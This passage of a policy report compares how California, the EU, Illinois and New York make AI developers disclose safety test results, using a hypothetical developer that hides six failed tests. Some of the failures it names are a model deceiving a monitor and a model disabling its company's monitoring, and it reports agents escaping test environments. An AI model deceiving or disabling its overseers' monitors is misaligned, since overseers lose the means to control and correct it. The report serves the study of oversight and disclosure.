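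Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to assess the law, but he expected audits to return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Audits began to return sooner, in September, when Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

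If the legislature adopts those recommendations, developers would have less freedom to decide which tests the law covers. For example, the state could require the experiment on deceiving a monitor even if a company had left it out of its framework. The public would learn the result only if the new law also required someone to publish it.

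## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU relies more on its regulator than California does. EU officials can see far more of a developer's test results than California officials can, though the public may see less. The difference comes from the EU AI Act, a 2024 law covering companies that offer AI in the EU, and from a Code of Practice that most leading American developers have signed.

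### What the Act requires

The Act calls developers "providers" and calls models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, "general-purpose AI models". Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation that includes "its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can ask for this documentation, but Article 53 doesn't require providers to send it unasked. Providers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do.

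Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish only one document, a summary of the content they used for training. The summary may give a novelist some indication of whether a model was trained on her books, but the article gives her no right to learn whether the model passed its safety tests.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, document its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Annex XI also requires the provider to document its evaluation strategies and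 results in detail. None of these provisions requires a provider to list its tests before running them.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can show compliance by following it. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

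### The Model Report

A company that follows the chapter first writes a safety framework, as in California, and then a Model Report for each model it puts on the EU market. It must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks. On evaluations, the Model Report must contain:

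- all results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of the model;
- how the company ran and scored each evaluation, which tasks it used and how it drew out the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare with human performance, where that applies, and across versions of the model and test settings;
- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
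- the access and resources that the company gave its own testers and independent outside evaluators;
- any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, with the reasons for choosing them or for having none.

The company must also explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report must describe the company's tests, but it doesn't have to explain why the company chose them over others. The company's internal records, which the AI Office can request, must cover its evaluation "strategies".

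The report must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This requirement should reduce the gap that Bowen and colleagues found in developers' testing.

The random examples let officials check whether the company scored the answers sensibly, but five are too few to check a failure rate. If a model refuses 92% of harmful requests, the chance that five random examples will all be refusals is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. Officials would need 36 examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The Code allows them to ask for a larger sample.

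A company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the company provides an interim version at once. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the test results behind that judgement. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office saw those results.

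After release, the company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, such as a new ability or a serious incident. It must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, so officials could notice if a result disappeared between versions.

### Outside evaluators

The Code requires independent evaluators to test a model before release unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A company is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must receive adequate time and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They can send the AI Office their own account of the access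 they received, which makes it harder for a company to exaggerate how closely outsiders examined its model.

A second group of evaluators gets free access to the model after release. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code is considerably stronger on this point than California's SB 53, because legislators removed the rules on outside evaluators from that bill before passing it. An evaluator who repeated one of the developer's failed tests on the released model could publish the result, even without knowing that the developer had got the same one.

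But companies publish their own criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the standards for independence were still unsettled in mid-2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The Code also doesn't require evaluators to publish anything. In the case of 20 research teams and one alarming paper, the Code would do little, because the 19 teams that found nothing could stay silent.

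### What the public receives

Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Code doesn't define when publication is necessary, so the company makes the first judgement. It could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. An outside researcher could reply that she can't help to assess a risk without knowing what the company found. Her argument seems to fit the Code's purpose better, but her only obvious way to press it is to complain to the Office.

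If a company does publish a summary, it must describe its safeguards and the results of its risk assessment at a "high level". It can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

A company that also falls under SB 53 can't use these exceptions to avoid California's transparency report. Europeans can read that report too, so the public may learn more about a model's catastrophic risks through California law than through the European Code.

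### The twenty tests under the Code

The Code would give the AI Office much more information about the developer whose model failed six of its 20 safety tests. The table uses the same six failures as the example for California's law, on the assumption that the developer follows the Code and releases the model.

| Failed test | Model Report for the AI Office | Published summary, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
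| A. Advice to a user in a mental health crisis | Only if the company has identified harm to public mental health as a systemic risk | Probably nothing |
| B. Deceiving a monitor, in an experiment outside the framework | The result, unless the company can argue that the experiment was not an evaluation | Perhaps an overall conclusion on loss of control |
| C. One of five biological weapons tests (the model passed four) | All five results, with methods and examples | Perhaps an overall conclusion |
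| D. A cyberattack test whose details would help attackers | The result and the details | A general description without the details |
| E. Disabling the company's own monitoring during internal use | The result, as evidence on loss of control | Perhaps an overall conclusion on loss of control |
| F. A chemical weapons test that put the model over the danger threshold | The result, and the reasons for releasing the model anyway | A general description of the risk and the safeguards |

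If all 14 passes concerned systemic risks and the company left out only test A, officials would count 14 passes in 19 tests, or 74%, close to the true 70%. Readers of the summary might learn only that the company had assessed four risks and found them acceptable. Without the number of tests, they could not work out a pass rate.

The difference between what the AI Office and the public would learn is clearest for Test C. The company can't give the AI Office only its overall conclusion on biological weapons, because one failure in five is plainly relevant to understanding the risk. The public summary needs only a high-level description, so the company could say there what it might have said under SB 53, that the model did not reach its threshold.

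The AI Office might not receive all of test D either, because companies may redact a Model Report when national security laws that apply to them require it. For example, an American developer that had tested a model with classified information about nuclear weapons might have to withhold its most alarming results from European officials.

If the company used the model internally but never released it, it would apparently not have to write a Model Report, so test E might never appear in one. However, the duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. A company must send its first report on a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. California's incident rules may not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt, but the European rules cover serious cyberattacks even when nobody is hurt.

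### Tests that the company did not rely on

Suppose the company had decided that test C was badly designed and had based its conclusion on the other four biological tests. It would still have to include the failure in the Model Report, because the Code requires all results relevant to understanding the risk, whether or not the company relied on them. The company could explain in the report why it distrusted the test.

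Test B is the hardest case. The Code defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so a company might claim that its experiment on deceiving a monitor was basic research rather than a model evaluation. It might lose that argument, because under the Code signatories are to interpret every provision in light of its purpose, and the Code links deception to loss of control. But the company would need to make the argument only if the Office had heard about the experiment.

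A separate duty to keep records makes such omissions riskier. The company must keep a detailed description of the evaluations it conducts under the chapter, including their results, for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. Signatories meet the extra documentation requirements of Annex XI this way, according to the transparency chapter published by the European Commission (2025). The duty isn't limited to tests the company considers relevant, so it comes closer to requiring a full list of tests than anything in SB 53. It also covers the quick automated checks companies run during development, although the Code doesn't specify whether every run needs its own entry.

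Officials can get a partial schedule of those checks from the company's framework, which must describe the points during development at which the company will test a model, such as after a certain amount of training. If the company committed to checks at five points and its records contained results for four, the Office could ask about the fifth. But if the company ran an extra test between those points and never recorded it, officials would need computing logs or an employee's account to find it, as with the developer's 21st test.

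### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include Meta or any well-known Chinese developer.

Meta did not sign the Code, which it had said would set Europe "down the wrong path", as TechInformed reported when the first signatures appeared. It later joined a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, which does not concern safety tests. Meta's absence from this Code matters because the company builds advanced models, and these were among the models involved in the hacking incidents of summer 2026, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

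A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and use other means to show the Commission that it does. Articles 53 and 55 don't mention a Model Report, random examples or publication by outside evaluators, so the Commission would have to decide whether the company's alternative was adequate. For signatories, the Commission promised to focus on whether they keep to the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. This lighter treatment gives companies a reason to sign, but it could also make officials less inclined to investigate beyond what a signatory reports.

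### The Commission's powers and first requests

The duties on new models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

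For selective reporting, the AI Office's power to demand information may matter more than the size of the fine. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request to a model provider must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. SB 53 bans false and misleading statements, so a company could argue that it only left something out. If the AI Office asked for every biological test on a model and the company listed four out of five, the answer would be incomplete even if every statement in it were true. The Office can also run its own tests if the answers aren't sufficient.

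The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. In one set, the Office asked about safety, security, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

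The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system (a finished product rather than a model), and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. If the same rule applied to models, a company could omit a failed test from its answer with less risk until the Commission issued a formal decision.

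The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, warned that competition might lead companies to release products without enough testing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

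On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, asking how many incidents there were, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, so the gaps need not mean that anyone had concealed an incident.

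At that point the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August questions. Virkkunen said a formal investigation could follow, and the Commission had apparently not fined anyone under these rules. The Commission had not made public whether it had asked any developer for its complete evaluation records.

### The public database of high-risk systems

The Act creates a public register, but for a different purpose. Article 49 requires providers to register certain "high-risk" AI systems before putting them on the market, and Article 71 requires the Commission to run the database. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants and those used to decide who gets a loan. Public authorities that use such systems must register too.

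An entry identifies the provider and the system, states the system's purpose, briefly describes how it works, and shows whether it is still on sale and in which countries. Entries on systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments passed in 2026, postponed the main duties on the high-risk systems in this database until 2 December 2027, so the database can't yet be used to judge how well such a register works.

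The database lists products because the high-risk rules follow the pattern of European product safety law. A manufacturer checks its product, declares that it meets the requirements and puts it on sale, and the authorities need to know who made it and where it went. A company should have finished testing a hiring tool by the time it registers the tool. A job applicant could find out from the database that the tool exists, but not that it had failed three tests for bias before passing a fourth. Frontier models themselves are not in the database, even though their providers have the most detailed reporting duties.

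### Disclosure to a regulator alone

The best argument for the European approach is that a company can tell a regulator things it couldn't safely publish. Officials can read the prompts and the model's answers from a biological weapons test, which could help someone make a weapon if they were made public. Confidentiality also protects commercial secrets, so companies have one less reason to keep their accounts vague. Officials can also require a company to supply missing information, which outside critics can't do.

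Medicine offers some evidence that disclosure to a regulator can work, at least for the regulator's own decisions. The FDA judged the antidepressant trials on the full record, but this did little for doctors, who kept reading the misleading journal articles. A European hospital choosing an AI model could likewise see only a reassuring summary on the developer's website, while regulators in Brussels hold the complete results.

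The AI Office also starts with less information than the FDA had. Drug companies had to register their trials with the FDA in advance, so the agency knew which results to expect. The AI Office normally learns of a test from the company that ran it, after the company knows the result.

The AI Office also has a small staff. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100. They assumed that the chapter would apply to at most 15 companies. With that many, the Office would have fewer than three safety employees per company, and they would have other work besides reading reports. That may be enough to read every Model Report, but probably not to look for tests that the reports leave out.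 The Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, which could help it find missing tests. A company's employee who knows that a test is missing can use the whistleblower channel, but outsiders who have never seen a Model Report will rarely know enough to file a complaint.

Outsiders have already used public documents to find gaps. The Midas Project noticed OpenAI's missing risk levels because it could compare the company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 with what OpenAI had published for each model. That framework lists the same four risks as the Code, so if OpenAI put those models on the EU market, the AI Office should have received the company's assessments of all four. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. Virkkunen's remark about the press shows that even a regulator with mandatory incident reports depends partly on public information.

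Secrecy also makes the system itself hard to judge. DeVito and colleagues could measure how many sponsors reported on time because ClinicalTrials.gov was public. No outsider can calculate a similar figure for Model Reports, and an accident might be the first sign that companies were routinely omitting failed tests.

The AI Office could reduce this problem without publishing dangerous details. For each model, it could announce when it received the report, how many evaluations the report covered for each risk, and whether independent evaluators took part. If the Office counted five biological tests and the company's summary included only four, outsiders would know to ask about the fifth. The Office would need to define what counts as one evaluation and check that the Act's confidentiality rules allow it to publish these counts. The counts would be complete only if the company had reported every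 test to the Office.

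## Laws that add outside auditors: Illinois, New York and California in 2026

Developers choose what goes into their transparency reports, so readers can't tell whether they left out a failed test, but an auditor with access to the company's records might. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, neither of which makes developers hire an auditor.

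### How an auditor could find a missing test

Suppose an auditor visits the developer that ran 20 safety tests and reported only the 14 passes. If she starts from the system card and asks for the evidence behind each result, she will confirm all 14 results but never learn of the six failures. To find them, she must start from records that exist regardless of the result, such as computing logs, and check whether each test appears on the card.

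She doesn't have to trace every test. If the logs show 20 tests and she picks five at random, the chance that all five are among the 14 published ones is

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 13%.

She therefore has an 87% chance of catching at least one omission. If a developer ran 21 tests and hid only one, five random picks would include the hidden test only 24% of the time. Sampling works well for exposing a habit of leaving out failures, but it will probably miss the single result that a company most wants to hide.

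The calculation also assumes that the auditor can identify separate tests in the logs. A log may show that a model answered 500 questions about viruses without showing whether this was a formal evaluation, a trial run or a side project. The auditor would need an explanation, probably from the people she is auditing. A list of planned tests, filed before the results were known, would give her something more reliable to compare with the logs.

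### The Illinois audit

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its main duties apply to the same large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

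The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the section on frontier AI frameworks, but it also covers the transparency report, the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The transparency report must summarise the assessments done under the framework and their results, so an auditor can't properly certify it without finding out which assessments the company did.

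The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It may make her read them on its premises, forbid her to copy them, restrict her notes and bind her to confidentiality. Her report must include:

- whether the company substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them;
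- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information she reviewed;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary.

An outside audit would make several of the six failures harder to hide. The auditor could read the redacted details of the cyberattack test. She could compare the internal test, in which the model disabled the company's monitoring, with the summary the company sent to the state. If the transparency report mentioned only the four biological tests that the model had passed, she could ask whether the framework required a fifth. But she would have no duty to look for the failed mental health test, because the harm is not catastrophic. She would also have no duty to look for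 the experiment on deceiving a monitor if the company had kept it outside its framework.

Even for tests within the framework, the act does not expressly tell the auditor to check that the list is complete. The auditor must describe only "material" deviations, and a company could argue that omitting one biological test in five is immaterial when the overall conclusion stands. The company could also refuse to hand over its computing logs on the grounds that they are not reasonably necessary, and the act does not require it to keep them. It must keep the audit report but, as in California, not the results of tests that were never recorded in a document.

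If the auditor does find an omission, the company should have difficulty keeping it secret. It may redact her report only on much the same grounds as in California, such as trade secrets and public safety. Those grounds could justify hiding how a test worked, but rarely the fact that a test was missing. However, the company makes the redactions itself. State officials receive a redacted copy, and even if they ask to see the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The whistleblower section protects employees who deal with critical safety risks but does not mention outside auditors.

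The audit may also come too late for many readers. A developer could release a model just after one yearly audit and replace it before the next, so customers would learn of a missing test only after they had stopped using the model. Even so, a company that expects an audit might leave out fewer tests.

A company that skips the audit, publishes a non-compliant report or breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty section contains no fine for auditors who do careless work. Illinois may let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own law only if that standard requires substantially equivalent independent audits.

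Illinois also requires large developers to publish the summaries of their assessments in a machine-readable format, which could help outsiders even without an auditor. A researcher could write a program that compares each new model's summary with the previous model's and flags a biology result that has disappeared. As with the Evaluation Cards tool, a missing result would be a reason to question the company, but it wouldn't show whether the company had run the test.

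### New York's test records

New York's legislature came closer to solving the problem of missing records, then changed course. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the National Law Review, that version would have required large developers to keep records of the specific tests and results used in any assessment of a model for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The records would have had to be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. An earlier bill text from the New York State Senate also called for developers to record the information "as and when reasonably possible".

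The public would not have seen these records, so readers of a system card would still have counted 14 passes. But a developer that deleted its bad results or failed to record them would have broken the law. An investigator could also have caught a company that misreported a failure as a pass by repeating the test from the record. The duty had a loophole because it covered only tests "used in" an assessment. A company could have run a biological test, disliked the result, and claimed that the test played no part in assessing the model.

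Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article, including its duty to keep test records, and replaces it with one modelled on California's law, which has no such duty either. The amended act also does not require an audit.

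The loss matters outside New York too, because the largest developers operate in several states. An Illinois auditor could have asked for records a company already kept for New York, and the company could hardly have argued that producing them was a burden.

The amended act, in force from 1 January 2027, does give New York one power that could repair some of the damage. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after a safety incident, plans and protocols, and copies of frameworks. A rule requiring companies to state how many tests they ran in each risk category would seem to fit that purpose, but a developer might challenge it as going beyond what lawmakers intended, because they had just removed a duty to keep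 test records.

### California's registered auditors

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for firms that audit AI companies. Neither law restores the yearly audit that legislators had dropped from SB 53.

SB 813 creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish approval criteria covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under review. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organizations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

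The organizations must report to the state every year on their own methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company. SB 813 would not require a company that hired one to publish conclusions it disliked, so selective reporting could move from the tests to the audits.

Companies also have less reason to hire an approved auditor than they would have had under an early draft of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under that draft, if an approved body had certified a model, courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. The presumption would have made audits more common, but it might also have led developers to seek the most lenient certifier.

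AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors rather than evaluations. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit the law covers without registering. Each auditor will receive a number to display in advertisements. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General.

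Anyone can easily look up an auditor's registration number, just as they can look up the one that medical journals require with a manuscript. But the auditor's number identifies the auditor, while the journals' number leads to the study and its planned primary outcome. A customer could confirm that a registered firm had audited a developer and still not know whether the developer had run 14 tests or 20.

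| | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks required from | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Published test results | Summaries, machine-readable | Summaries | Summaries |
| Outside audit of large developers | Every year | None | Voluntary |
| Duty to keep detailed test records | None | In the 2025 version, removed in 2026 | None |
| Public list | Large developers | Large developers | Auditors, by 2029 |
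| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

### The design in "Frontier AI Auditing"

"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes more than any of these laws require. Its audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The last category would include the failed mental health test, which none of the three state laws covers.

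Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first as a baseline for all frontier AI, although auditors at that level can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. They set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They also want companies to pilot the top two levels early to help make them feasible.

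The Illinois act does not specify a level. It requires an assessment of internal controls, which suggests the second level because it concerns how the company works and not just how one model performs. But an auditor could probably satisfy the act's wording at the first level, by reading only documents the company selected.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access at higher levels of assurance. This may include access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records, staff interviews, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records are the most useful for finding an omitted test, because a large evaluation uses computing power whether or not the company reports the result. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on site, or an AI system could summarise files that no outsider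 may see. A summary would be a poor way to look for omissions, since the auditor would have to trust that it was complete.

The proposal also addresses the delay in a yearly audit. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor fast-changing parts of the system. They would specify the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

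### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses its auditor and pays it. The act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on payment. These rules stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor that finds missing tests may still lose next year's contract to a less strict firm.

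Brundage and colleagues suggest protections against this. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

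California dropped a proposed waiting period for auditors. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the digest, the enacted version bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company they are auditing only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That may still exclude a recent employee, depending on how each case is judged.

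Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. California's power to strike auditors from its registry is a partial version of this, but it will depend largely on complaints, and readers who can't see that a test was omitted have little basis for making one.

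### Checking that the list is complete

None of the three states expressly requires an auditor to find out how many tests a developer ran and compare that number with its report. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and they want auditors to verify its claims against non-public records. But their eight design principles do not include a check for missing tests.

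Such a check would add little text to an auditor's report. The report could state how many evaluations of each risk the auditor found in the company's records, how many of them the transparency report included, and why the others were missing. It would not have to reveal dangerous details. The auditor would also have to say which records she searched, because a count based on the company's own list would be of little use.

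Requiring auditors to check for missing tests may not take a new law. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so the check could become part of an audit if the profession adopted it. California's agency must convene working groups on standards for its approved auditors, and these groups, which include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts, could recommend the same check. The engineers would know better than most which logs a company keeps, but they would also be helping to write the standard for their own employers' audits.

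### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary promises in September 2026 that could bring outsiders in sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to commit the company to accepting embedded evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

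Unlike a yearly auditor, evaluators who work inside a company may hear about a test before anyone knows the result. If they had attended the meeting where the team planned the developer's 20 tests, they would not have to reconstruct them from old logs. They could expose the six missing results if they can publish the number of tests without the company's consent. But if the company controls what they publish, their presence might give readers more confidence in the system card than it deserves.

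On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press. The accord covers Meta, which refused to sign the European Code of Practice. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that appointed no auditor would be embarrassed but not fined. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor could violate SB 53, which already bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

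It is uncertain whether either company had an embedded evaluator working by late November 2026, or whether any signatory of the accord had appointed its auditor. The state laws had not yet led to any required audits, and Illinois will not require the first until 2028.
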